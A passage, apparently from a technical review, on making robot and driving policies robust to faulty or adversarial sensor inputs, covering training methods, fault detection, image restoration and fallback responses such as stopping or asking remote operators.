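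The last row of the table shows a test of whether any smoothing of the network would have done as well. In this test, the extra term compared views of different moments, which need different actions. This pushed the network towards one average action for every situation, and performance collapsed.

In these tests, the moved cameras came from the same range of positions as the training views. When Huang and colleagues trained on only part of that range, the consistency objective still beat plain paired training for cameras further around the table, further away, or turned further than any in training. But it did worse than plain paired training when the camera was raised to 15 degrees after training at 8 degrees. It also lowered success with the usual camera, which it had not done with the full range.

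On a real arm with three synchronised training cameras, the objective raised success from 48 to 67 of 90 trials when the cameras were in new positions. With cameras in the training positions, the two methods performed about equally, at 80 and 79. The gains were largest for a new position that was higher and angled more steeply down, the opposite of the simulated result for height. This may be because the real training cameras already differed in several ways at once.

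When a robot has two cameras, software that changes the colours or background of each recorded image separately can make the two views disagree. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 896 policies to test whether this matters in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*. On average, mismatched textures, lighting or object colours made almost no difference to success. When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimetres in both images, success was 3.3 points lower if the shifts were in different directions than if they matched. Developers therefore probably need to match positions across cameras, but not colours.

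### Removing inputs during training

A policy may depend on one channel because nothing in training discouraged it. Suppose that in training two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, always equal the correct command, and the policy outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any weights that add up to 1 then give the correct command. If training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the output drops to zero when the first sensor fails and reads zero.

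Now suppose that training replaces each reading with zero 10% of the time, never both at once. The average squared error, divided by x², is

0.8(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.1(1 − w₁)² + 0.1(1 − w₂)²

which is smallest when both weights are 9/17, or about 0.53. Losing either sensor now leaves 53% of the correct command. But with both sensors working, the command is 6% too large, so the protection has a price. A neural network can partly avoid this price by recognising that an input is missing and using different weights when it is.

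In *How to Sense the World*, Vasco, Yin and colleagues (2022) gave agents both images and sound, then removed one. Their model learned a shared summary of the two inputs, and training pushed the summary made from either input alone towards the one made from both. This was the only design they compared that coped with losing either input.

Choosing inputs to remove at random ignores which one the policy depends on. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, instead removed the dominant one. Their two-armed robot used three cameras, an instruction in words, and the electric currents in its motors, which reveal contact. Each training step worked as follows:

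1. The program measured what share of the network's attention went to vision, language and motor currents.
2. In a proportion of the next step's examples, it set the input with the largest share to zero. This proportion rose to 60% during training and fell back to zero at the end.
3. An extra term in the loss, based on entropy, rewarded the network for spreading its attention evenly.

The robot then attempted six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug, five times each. In the fault condition, it lost all three cameras at once for a random 10% of its action chunks.

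| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Dominant input removed | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random input removed | 4 of 30 | not tested |

The fall from 14 to 2 is too large to be due to chance. The new policy also made smaller jumps when the cameras cut out. With every input working, however, it failed all five attempts to close a zipper, while the ordinary policy succeeded three times. Five trials are too few to show whether the new policy is worse at this task, but relying less on vision could make it harder to grip a small tab.

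The version with random removal also lacked the entropy term, so its poor result doesn't show that choosing the target is essential. The entropy term had already balanced attention before any removal began, at 29% for language, 37% for vision and 34% for the motor currents. The final policy had the same shares.

Balanced attention may not be what protects a policy. Suh and colleagues adjusted the attention of an ordinary π0.5 to match that of a version trained with blackouts. With the outside camera blacked out, the ordinary policy's success rate rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%, compared with 94.7% for the blackout-trained version. Putting the blackout-trained version's vision-language network into the ordinary policy raised its success rate to 90.0%, so most of the improvement came from changes to that network.

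### Repairs that bring new hazards

The blackout training that Suh and colleagues used is a simple form of input removal. They blacked out a camera in 20% of the training examples and left everything else unchanged. These are the percentages of tasks that π0.5 with proprioception completed on one LIBERO suite:

| Camera blacked out in training | No fault | Outside camera black | Outside camera frozen | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
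|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| outside | 94.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| wrist | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| either, 10% each | 94.3 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

Random removal worked well here and did not measurably reduce performance when the cameras were working. But training without one camera did not help when the other was lost. Training on blackouts of both cameras protected against both kinds of blackout, but much less against freezing.

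A likely reason is that a policy that often loses its outside view learns to manage without it, so freezing that view also does less harm. A policy that may lose either camera can't learn to ignore both, so it has to choose which one to use based on the images. It may still use a frozen image because the image looks normal.

Training on camera blackouts had mixed effects on safety. With proprioception, a frozen outside camera led the arm to disturb another object in 25.3% of episodes, and training on outside-camera blackouts cut this to 6.0%. Without proprioception, training on wrist-camera blackouts reduced excessive joint speeds under a frozen wrist camera from 2.9% to 0.4% of steps. But the arm also touched objects other than the target in 10.0% of steps, up from 5.9%, and completed none of the tasks.

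Suh and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. For each camera and each part of the picture, they averaged the features the network computes from normal images. When an image was entirely black or exactly repeated the previous one, they replaced its features with these averages. This removes the outdated scene from a frozen image but gives the policy no information about the current scene.

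For π0.5 with proprioception and an outside camera frozen from the start, the replacement raised successes from 9 to 102 of 150 and reduced disturbance of other objects. With a black outside camera, successes rose from 34 to 97, but the share of episodes in which the arm disturbed another object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Blackout tends to make the arm move less, which keeps it away from other objects. Suh and colleagues suggest that the policy may treat the average features as a real view and start moving in response.

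The replacement also reduced successes when the wrist camera failed at the moment of grasping, from 115 to 76 under blackout and from 103 to 71 under freezing. In GR00T, it improved performance when the outside camera froze but hurt it when that camera went black. The same repair can therefore help with one task and hurt another, depending on when the fault begins.

### Training against the worst error

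Random corruption rarely produces the most harmful error of a given size. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues modelled the problem of preparing for that error as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model. This model adds an adversary ν to the usual loop between agent and world. In each state *s*, the adversary chooses a false reading s̃ from a permitted set B(*s*), usually all readings in which every number is within ε of its true value. The policy π acts on s̃, while the reward and the next state still depend on *s*.

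The goal is to find the policy with the best result against its own worst adversary:

max_π min_ν E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In an ordinary Markov decision process, where the agent sees the true state, at least one policy is best from every starting state. This policy can be stationary and Markov, meaning it follows the same rule at every step and uses only the current state. An adversary can make such a policy impossible.

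Suppose a mug's handle points left or right, and the adversary can make either mug look like the other. The robot gets one attempt and earns 1 for reaching to the correct side. Let *p* be the probability that it reaches left when the reading says "left", and *q* the probability that it reaches left when the reading says "right". The adversary picks the worse reading each time, so the expected rewards are

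left-handled mug: min(p, q)

right-handled mug: 1 − max(p, q)

These add up to 1 − |p − q|, which is never more than 1, so no policy is best for both kinds of mug. Always reaching left is best for left-handled mugs and earns nothing for the others, while always reaching right does the reverse. Trusting the reading (p = 1, q = 0) earns nothing for either kind, and tossing a coin earns 0.5 for each. Designers therefore have to decide how much each starting state matters. In longer tasks, an agent with memory can sometimes do better, because a series of readings rules out more possibilities than a single one.

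Finding the best policy against such an adversary is difficult, but a simpler goal follows from asking how much harm false readings can do. Let *D* be the most that a permitted false reading can change the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance. If the gripper closes with probability 0.9 on the true reading and 0.6 on the worst false one, *D* is 0.3. At each step, the false reading then causes a different action with probability at most *D*. If each step is worth at most 1, the argument used earlier for imitation errors limits the expected loss over *T* steps to *D* × T(T + 1)/2. So training can add a penalty for large changes in behaviour:

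ordinary loss + κ Σₛ max_{s̃ ∈ B(s)} D(π(· | s), π(· | s̃))

The sum runs over states from the training data, a search approximates the worst s̃, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Implementations often use other measures of the difference between action probabilities. A policy that ignores its sensors has a penalty of zero, so too large a κ also makes the agent insensitive to real changes, which worsens its performance on clean inputs.

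### What worst-case training gains

This penalty, or regulariser, makes the policy steadier but doesn't make it account for future false readings. In an example from Nakanishi and colleagues, an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog it should take the wide bridge, even if its steering is steady. Earlier methods instilled this caution by training an agent and an adversary in turn, which roughly doubled the experience needed.

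Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the second round of training. The adversary gains whatever the agent loses, so the agent's estimate of future reward, with the sign reversed, is also the adversary's estimate. One version of their method, VALT-SOFT, uses this estimate to generate false readings, with the most harmful ones appearing most often. The table gives average rewards for four simulated robots, first with true readings and then under the most damaging of the attacks tested. All three methods build on the learning algorithm SAC.

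| Robot | Standard SAC | SAC with the regulariser | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 → −51 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 5,881 → 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 → 2,979 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 3,228 → 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 → 337 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 5,604 → 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 → −1,953 | 6,790 → 68 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

Protection reduced the normal reward by almost half in HalfCheetah. It caused little or no measurable loss in the other three tasks, though it was hardly necessary in Hopper. The simple regulariser was slightly better than VALT-SOFT in Walker2d. An older algorithm with the regulariser also withstood attacks slightly better in Ant, with a worst score of 3,196, but it needed 10 million steps of experience instead of 3 million.

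Too much exposure to the adversary can also ruin training. In Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when every reading during data collection was false, because the agent became too pessimistic. An even mixture of true and false readings generally worked well. All these results apply only to errors of up to ε in each reading.

### Preparing for many faults at once

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, applied worst-case training to π0. They trained it to give the same actions for clean and corrupted inputs, and they also added the most harmful small errors to the actions it was learning. To decide which input corruption to train on next, they gave each type a score:

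recent increase in loss + α√(log n / nᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of training steps so far, nᵢ is the number that used corruption *i*, and α controls how much the program explores. The program often picks corruptions that do a lot of damage, and the second term makes it occasionally return to ones it has rarely used.

Guo and colleagues tested 17 disturbances on LIBERO. The table shows their average success rates within each group and includes a version of π0 trained on randomly chosen input corruptions.

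| Disturbance | π0 | Random corruption | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Camera images (6 types) | 62.6% | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Instructions (3 types) | 80.9% | 69.3% | 88.5% |
| Surroundings (3 types) | 74.8% | 67.2% | 76.9% |
| Actions (5 types) | 44.5% | 44.3% | 53.3% |

Training with random corruption raised average success on damaged images but made the policy worse at handling reworded instructions and irrelevant objects. RobustVLA raised success in every group of disturbances, with almost no loss on clean inputs. Most of its gain came from disturbances like those in its training, such as dead pixels, where success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. Under an external force, which was not in the training, success rose only 3.7 points. The six image disturbances don't include frozen, delayed or swapped images.

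A broader comparison suggests that robust training helps less against severe faults. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robust reinforcement learning methods and six standard ones under 220 disturbances. Scores were scaled so that two fixed reference scores for each task became 0 and 100. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances, but only 5.1 points higher under the strongest. When several disturbances occurred together, even the best methods fell below half of their normal score.

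The fault a method was designed for also did not reliably predict where it would do best. Among methods that learn by acting, ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against false observations, did best both when observations were wrong and when actions were wrong. Among methods that learn from stored data, the best method depended on the type of fault.

Here too, a policy can score well but behave unsafely. In a drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues found that a policy trained on randomly varied physics matched the 99.6% performance of a method designed for safety. But none of its episodes stayed within the permitted limit for joint violations, while 84% of the safety method's episodes did.

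### Would more data be enough?

Larger and more varied training datasets might make all this unnecessary. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size with a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl. They trained it on different numbers of demonstrations, then disturbed the lighting, the motors, the camera images and the spoken instructions, with ten trials for each kind of disturbance.

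| Demonstrations | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

More demonstrations clearly helped π0, but with 100 it still performed far worse than RobustVLA did with 25. Guo and colleagues think π0 had levelled off, but its last gain, from 60% to 65%, was a difference of only two trials out of 40, so a much larger dataset might narrow the gap further. The comparison also covered only one task.

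The variety of training data matters more than the amount. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the paired views alone provided 63 of the 70 points gained when cameras were moved, and the special objective added the other seven. A team that can collect demonstrations from many camera positions may not need much else.

But the training data has to vary in the same way as the fault. Jiang and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations with varied textures and lighting, and success fell by 33 points when they shifted the target by 10 centimetres in the wrist camera's image. General pre-training doesn't guarantee protection either. π0.5 had learned from a wide range of robots and scenes in pre-training, but after fine-tuning with one camera position, it completed only 16.8% of tasks where the camera had moved.

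Some faults never appear in ordinary data, however much of it there is. For example, a million demonstrations recorded with working cameras include none in which the wrist camera's image freezes. Someone has to add such examples deliberately, which is itself a special method.

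## Can an agent detect a bad input and work around it?

An arm whose wrist camera has frozen still has a working outside camera, but it can only benefit from that if it stops relying on the frozen view. Doing so takes four steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong, for example because the picture stays still while the arm moves.
2. Find the faulty channel, which here is the wrist camera and not a joint sensor.
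3. Judge whether the fault matters. An arm that already holds the bowl can often finish without the wrist view.
4. Choose a response, such as stopping or continuing with the outside camera.

A system can do one of these well and another badly. For example, a program that detects every blurred image will stop a robot needlessly if the blur doesn't affect its task.

### Spare sensors and voting

The classical approach is to install several sensors for the same quantity. With two, as on the 737 MAX, a disagreement reveals a fault but not which sensor has it. With three, the controller can use the middle reading, so one faulty sensor can't pull the result outside the range of the other two. Inverse-variance weighting would instead blend the bad reading into the estimate.

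Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. A vote among three can fail only when at least two are wrong at once, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one thirtieth of the rate for a single sensor. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's faults affect all three together. The probability rises to about 0.0012, and most of that would remain however many identical sensors the engineers added. A shared fault may not even cause a disagreement, as with the Proton-M rocket's yaw sensors.

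Zollicoffer and colleagues prefer sensors that provide different data, such as a camera and lidar, over identical spares, because whatever interferes with one camera is likely to interfere with an identical one. A controller can't compare such different data directly, so it needs a model of what each sensor should output.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets that model from the robot's own movements. It uses the joint readings and recent commands to work out where the gripper should appear in the image and how the image should change. An image that stays still while the arm moves is suspicious, but stillness alone isn't proof of a fault, because the arm may be pausing.

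In tests with the robot model π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks, the program raised success from 76.2% to 86.0% when images reached the model late, and from 49.3% to 90.3% when a patterned patch covered part of each image. Performance without disturbances stayed about the same. The program repairs the patched area using an image saved before the patch appeared, so a patch that was there from the start would probably be harder to remove. If the images freeze, the program brings the arm to a controlled stop, which it did in every trial with frozen images.

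### Rejecting the most surprising sensors

A world model can check inputs without hand-written rules about geometry. As described earlier, DreamerV3 summarises the scene twice at each step, first from memory alone and then with the new observation. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

surprise = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)]

Here p(z) is the probability of each possible summary *z* before the observation arrives, and q(z) is its probability afterwards. If the observation doesn't change these probabilities, the surprise is zero.

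Suppose the model predicts only whether the road ahead is clear, and gives a probability of 0.9 that it is. A camera image that raises this probability to 0.95 has a surprise of 0.02 (using natural logarithms), while one that lowers it to 0.05 has a surprise of 1.99.

When an agent has several sensors, the method works as follows:

1. It gives the world model one sensor's data at a time, with the others blank, and calculates the surprise for each.
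2. Starting again with all the sensors, it blanks the most surprising one, then the next, and so on, calculating the surprise each time.
3. The policy acts on whichever version had the lowest surprise.

With six sensors, the shortcut takes at most 12 calculations, whereas trying every combination would take 63. In the tests, it usually did about as well as the full search. The world model has to learn to work with blank sensors, so its training includes modality dropout.

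Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the agent had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. Up to five sensors failed at once, through random noise, glare, unstable brightness or lag. The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the new method generally scored highest and its score dropped little as more sensors failed. Under random noise, it roughly matched an agent trained on that noise.

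In Safety Gymnasium, simulated robots have to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The agent had three overlapping camera views, and the method again handled corrupted views best. Its ratio of task score to safety violations was also competitive.

Lag was the hardest fault, and every agent got worse as it increased. This is probably because a slightly old image is close to what the world model predicts, so it causes less surprise than glare does.

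### Acting on a prediction when the only sensor fails

An agent with one camera has no other input to switch to if its images are corrupted. For such an agent, Zollicoffer and colleagues have the world model reconstruct each image, and they measure the error. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent rejects the image and acts on the world model's prediction instead. When it accepts an image again, it resets its memory to fit that image.

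On CARLA's four-lane road, this method scored highest under all five corruptions tested. Raising the share of corrupted images generally did more harm than corrupting each one more severely, probably because the agent's predictions drift further from reality the longer it goes without a good image.

In another test, a classifier trained to recognise random noise replaced the reconstruction error. With 75% of images corrupted, the agent scored 572 under random noise but −578 under glare. When it used surprise to reject images, it scored 242 under random noise and 100 under glare. Scores varied a lot between episodes, but a detector trained on one fault evidently can't be relied on to catch others.

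The reconstruction check evaluates each image without comparing it to earlier ones, so a frozen image would probably pass. The single-camera driving tests didn't include frozen or delayed images.

### Surprising but true

The multi-sensor tests always left at least one sensor unaffected, so the method always had a good input to find. A power fault or a software error could corrupt all the sensors.

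A more basic difficulty is that real events can be surprising too. If a pedestrian steps into the road, a correct image may lower the probability of a clear road from 0.9 to 0.05, and its surprise will be 1.99, the same as for a false image. Extra sensors don't necessarily help. If the camera and lidar both detect the pedestrian but a third sensor doesn't, a majority vote would stop the car, but an agent that chooses the least surprising sensor may choose the third, because it agrees with the prediction that the road is clear.

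Zollicoffer and colleagues briefly tested real changes in Crafter, a survival game, such as making some cows attack the player. They saw some signs of more stable behaviour, but considered this outside the main scope of their work. The driving results are therefore good evidence that the method can ignore corrupted sensors, but they don't show that it will respond properly to a rare event.

Waiting before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, because many real disturbances are brief. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, monitored a simulated four-legged robot this way. Their program raised no alarm in 64 fault-free walks of 20 seconds each, even though some included a hard push. But 64 walks are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 5.7% per walk, or about one every six minutes.

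The program was also slow to raise an alarm. It could do so after 5.5 seconds at the earliest, and only if roughly three quarters of the walk so far had looked abnormal. All the test faults were present from the first step. If a sensor instead broke after five seconds of normal walking, the program might need another 15 seconds to detect the fault.

### Finding the faulty sensor

The sensor with the strangest reading may not be the broken one. Ziegler and colleagues injected 37 sensor faults, and choosing the sensor with the most unusual reading identified only 8 of them. This is probably because one bad sensor makes the whole robot move oddly, so the healthy sensors also give unusual but accurate readings.

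Their program instead analyzes how each sensor affects the commands. It uses a simple model of the walking policy, which treats each command as a regular gait plus a sum of corrections from the individual sensors. When a correction is abnormal for that point in the stride, the program flags the sensors that push it furthest in the abnormal direction. It then replaces a flagged reading with its normal value for that point in the stride, or estimates a constant error and subtracts it.

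This identified 27 of the 37 faults. In one case, a sensor in the rear left leg read 0.3 radians too high, and the robot walked properly in 3 of 16 trials. Repairing the reading raised this to 16 of 16. These are the totals for 20 of the faults:

| Repair | Walked properly, of 640 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 259 |
| Detected and repaired during the walk | 382 |
| Sensor identified from earlier recordings of the same fault | 429 |
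| Faulty sensor known | 451 |

The totals may overstate how well the method works, because Ziegler and colleagues chose some of the faults after seeing how well an early version handled them. Diagnosis from earlier recordings raised the success rate by 44 percentage points on those faults but only 12 on the rest.

A more accurate model of the policy wouldn't necessarily find more faults. A second model, built from decision trees, predicted the policy's normal commands just as well but identified only 5 of the 37 faults.

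Hwang and colleagues compared the features that a policy's own image network computed before and after a camera changed, and the differences usually revealed which camera it was. But in X-VLA, the wrist camera's features predicted the loss of success better than the outside camera's, even though turning the outside camera did far more harm. A useful warning signal can therefore come from a camera that isn't the main cause of failure.

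### Would removing the fault help?

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, call the third step failure attribution. Let r(c; s) be the probability that the robot fails in scene *s* when the set of corruptions *c* is present. The benefit of removing corruption *k* is

Δₖ = r(c; s) − r(c without k; s)

If the robot fails 90% of the time in fog and blur together but 30% of the time in blur alone, removing the fog lowers its failure rate by 60 percentage points. Measuring this directly would mean repeating the task with and without the fog, which a robot in use can't do.

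Sobolewski and colleagues use one image and the instruction to estimate the benefit of removing a corruption. One small network turns these inputs into a code for the scene, and another produces a code for the corruptions, with a separate block of numbers for each known type. Training pushes a block towards zero when its corruption is absent. A third network predicts the risk of failure from both codes. For fog, the program sets the fog block to zero, keeps everything else the same and calculates how much the predicted risk falls.

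The separation matters because if the scene code also contained information about the fog, the third network could use it, and setting the fog block to zero would change little. Training discourages such leaks but didn't eliminate them in the tests, though they seemed to have little effect on the estimates.

Two corruptions can hide each other's effects. A change in either the lighting or the camera position usually made OpenVLA fail. When both had changed, the program estimated that correcting only the lighting would reduce the risk by 0.04, correcting only the view would reduce it by 0.19, and correcting both would reduce it by 0.86. The measured reduction from correcting both was 0.85. A technician who tried one repair at a time could wrongly conclude that neither was worth making.

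The researchers ran 2,500 simulated episodes for each of two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, and kept a fifth of them for testing. With several corruptions present, the new method's average error in the estimated benefit was 0.10 for OpenVLA and 0.06 for π0.5. Three general vision-language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had errors of 0.24 to 0.31.

That comparison is a little unfair because the general models scored responsibility from 0 to 10, and those scores needn't correspond to probabilities. A more useful measure is how much benefit a robot would lose by following each system's advice on what to fix first. For OpenVLA, the average loss was 0.01 with the new method and 0.10 with the best general model. For π0.5, the average losses were 0.005 and 0.026, so the general model's advice was nearly as good.

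The program can also predict whether an episode will fail. AUC measures its accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On corrupted episodes the AUC was about 0.92, but looking up the average failure rate for each combination of corruptions already gave 0.86. On clean episodes it was 0.51 at the first image and 0.72 at the last. The program is therefore mainly good at recognising harmful corruptions and much worse at predicting other failures.

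In tests on a real arm, the program correctly estimated that near-darkness was very harmful and that an extra object was almost harmless. But it can attribute failures only to the types of corruption in its training data.

### Restoring the image

A separate program can try to repair the image before the policy receives it, leaving the policy unchanged. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a network called the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) to turn damaged images into clean ones. The table shows the percentage of LIBERO tasks that π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller model, completed with and without CRT.

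| Image | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Random noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over half the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Black lines over a fifth of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

The recovery from 2% to 87% is impressive, but π0.5 did better with the noisy images than with the restored ones. The network also lowered SmolVLA's score on clean images by 10 points. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching the network on only when a program detects corruption.

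The black square also shows how restoration can mislead the policy. The square completely hides what is behind it, so CRT has to fill the gap using the surroundings and what it learned in training. It had trained on images from a successful run of each task in the test, with the same kinds of damage. If someone had moved the bowl, CRT might have painted an empty table over it, or a bowl where there was none. The policy would then receive a convincing but false image. These tests can't show how often that would happen.

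After a camera has moved, *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the depth of the scene and redraws it from the camera's original position. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 79.7% with the moved camera to 72.8% with the redrawn images, in which the robot's arm appeared torn into pieces. Drawing the arm separately, using its joint readings and a model of its shape, raised the success rate to 91.4%. Over all 1,599 camera tasks in LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 improved from 76.5% to 95.1%.

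On average, about 30% of the redrawn view comes from an old reference photograph, because the moved camera can't see those areas. When Lyu and colleagues used a photograph from a different task, success on long tasks fell by 7 to 21 points. The method also needs correct joint readings, and they have tested it only in simulation.

The benchmark may not be very good at exposing invented or outdated detail. In another test, instead of a live image, the outside view showed the reference photograph with the arm drawn in its current position. π0 still completed 87.0% of the tasks, compared with 68.0% using the real image from the moved camera. The live wrist camera probably helped, but it would also help if the objects were always in roughly the same place.

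The evidence is mixed on whether restoring images only when necessary is safer than restoring them all the time. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added noise and black patches to X-VLA's images in the middle of a task. A simple filter that ran only on visibly damaged images raised success by 7.0 percentage points. It rescued 33 of 300 attempts but spoiled 12 that would have succeeded without it. Running the filter all the time raised success by almost as much, 6.7 points, and didn't measurably hurt performance before the damage began.

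Restoring an altered input can lower performance even when the agent has correctly detected the change. A version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned to handle moved cameras during training completed 95.7% of the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks without restoration, but 91.1% when Lyu and colleagues restored the original view.

### Stopping, slowing, switching or asking

Suppose an input is false with probability *p*, acting on a false input costs H, and stopping costs S. If acting on a correct input costs nothing, stopping is better when

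pH > S

For a robot arm over a table, a collision might be 100 times as bad as a pause, so the arm should stop if the chance of a fault is above 1%. For a car in a motorway lane, stopping might be half as bad as driving on with a false image, so the threshold would be 50%. Stopping can also be unsafe for a walking robot in mid-stride, or for an arm that may drop what it is holding.

Slowing down gives the agent more time to find out what is wrong, though an arm moving in the wrong direction will still hit something eventually. If the agent takes half a second to detect a frozen camera, its arm travels 10 centimetres in that time at 20 centimetres per second, but only 2.5 centimetres at 5 centimetres per second.

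A related option is to take new images more often. ActFovea does this when its uncertainty is high, by carrying out fewer actions from each chunk. This can lower performance if the policy works best with long chunks. When Zhang and colleagues cut X-VLA's chunks from 16 actions to 2, its success rate after a mid-task change fell from 39.2% to 10.8%, and it also did far worse on tasks without such a change.

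Switching sensors works only if another sensor can supply the missing information, and the robot may have to move to get it. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) describes a robot that lost its forward view, stopped, turned about 180 degrees to point a working camera at its goal, and carried on. When one camera failed during a simulated run, robots that had started with two cameras reached their goal 74% of the time and had a 15% collision rate. Robots that had started with four reached it 92% of the time and had a 5% collision rate. The policy received the identity of the failed camera from the software, so these tests did not measure whether it could detect a failure or work out which camera had failed.

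A simple plausibility check can trigger a switch to another sensor. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), a robot looking for a box of chocolate pudding picked out a taller blue can because a book hid the box from the front camera. The repaired program checked the object's height, rejected the can and searched again with the wrist camera. This works well for a known object, but someone has to write a check for each task.

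Asking a person can resolve cases that the agent can't, as long as few agents ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed some replies.

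The traffic lights were dark during the San Francisco power outage, so the Waymo cars faced a surprising event, not a sensor fault. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, some of them blocking one another. Stopping can be safe for one car but harmful when many cars do it together.

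In a hypothetical case, 100 workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 200 requests a minute. If 300 arrive each minute, 1,000 are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car waits five minutes for an answer. One shared cause can overwhelm human help, just as it can make three identical sensors fail together.

Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park during the power cut, and later planned an update to let them cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". If the cars sent fewer requests to remote workers, the queue would be shorter, but the workers would have fewer chances to catch a car's mistake.
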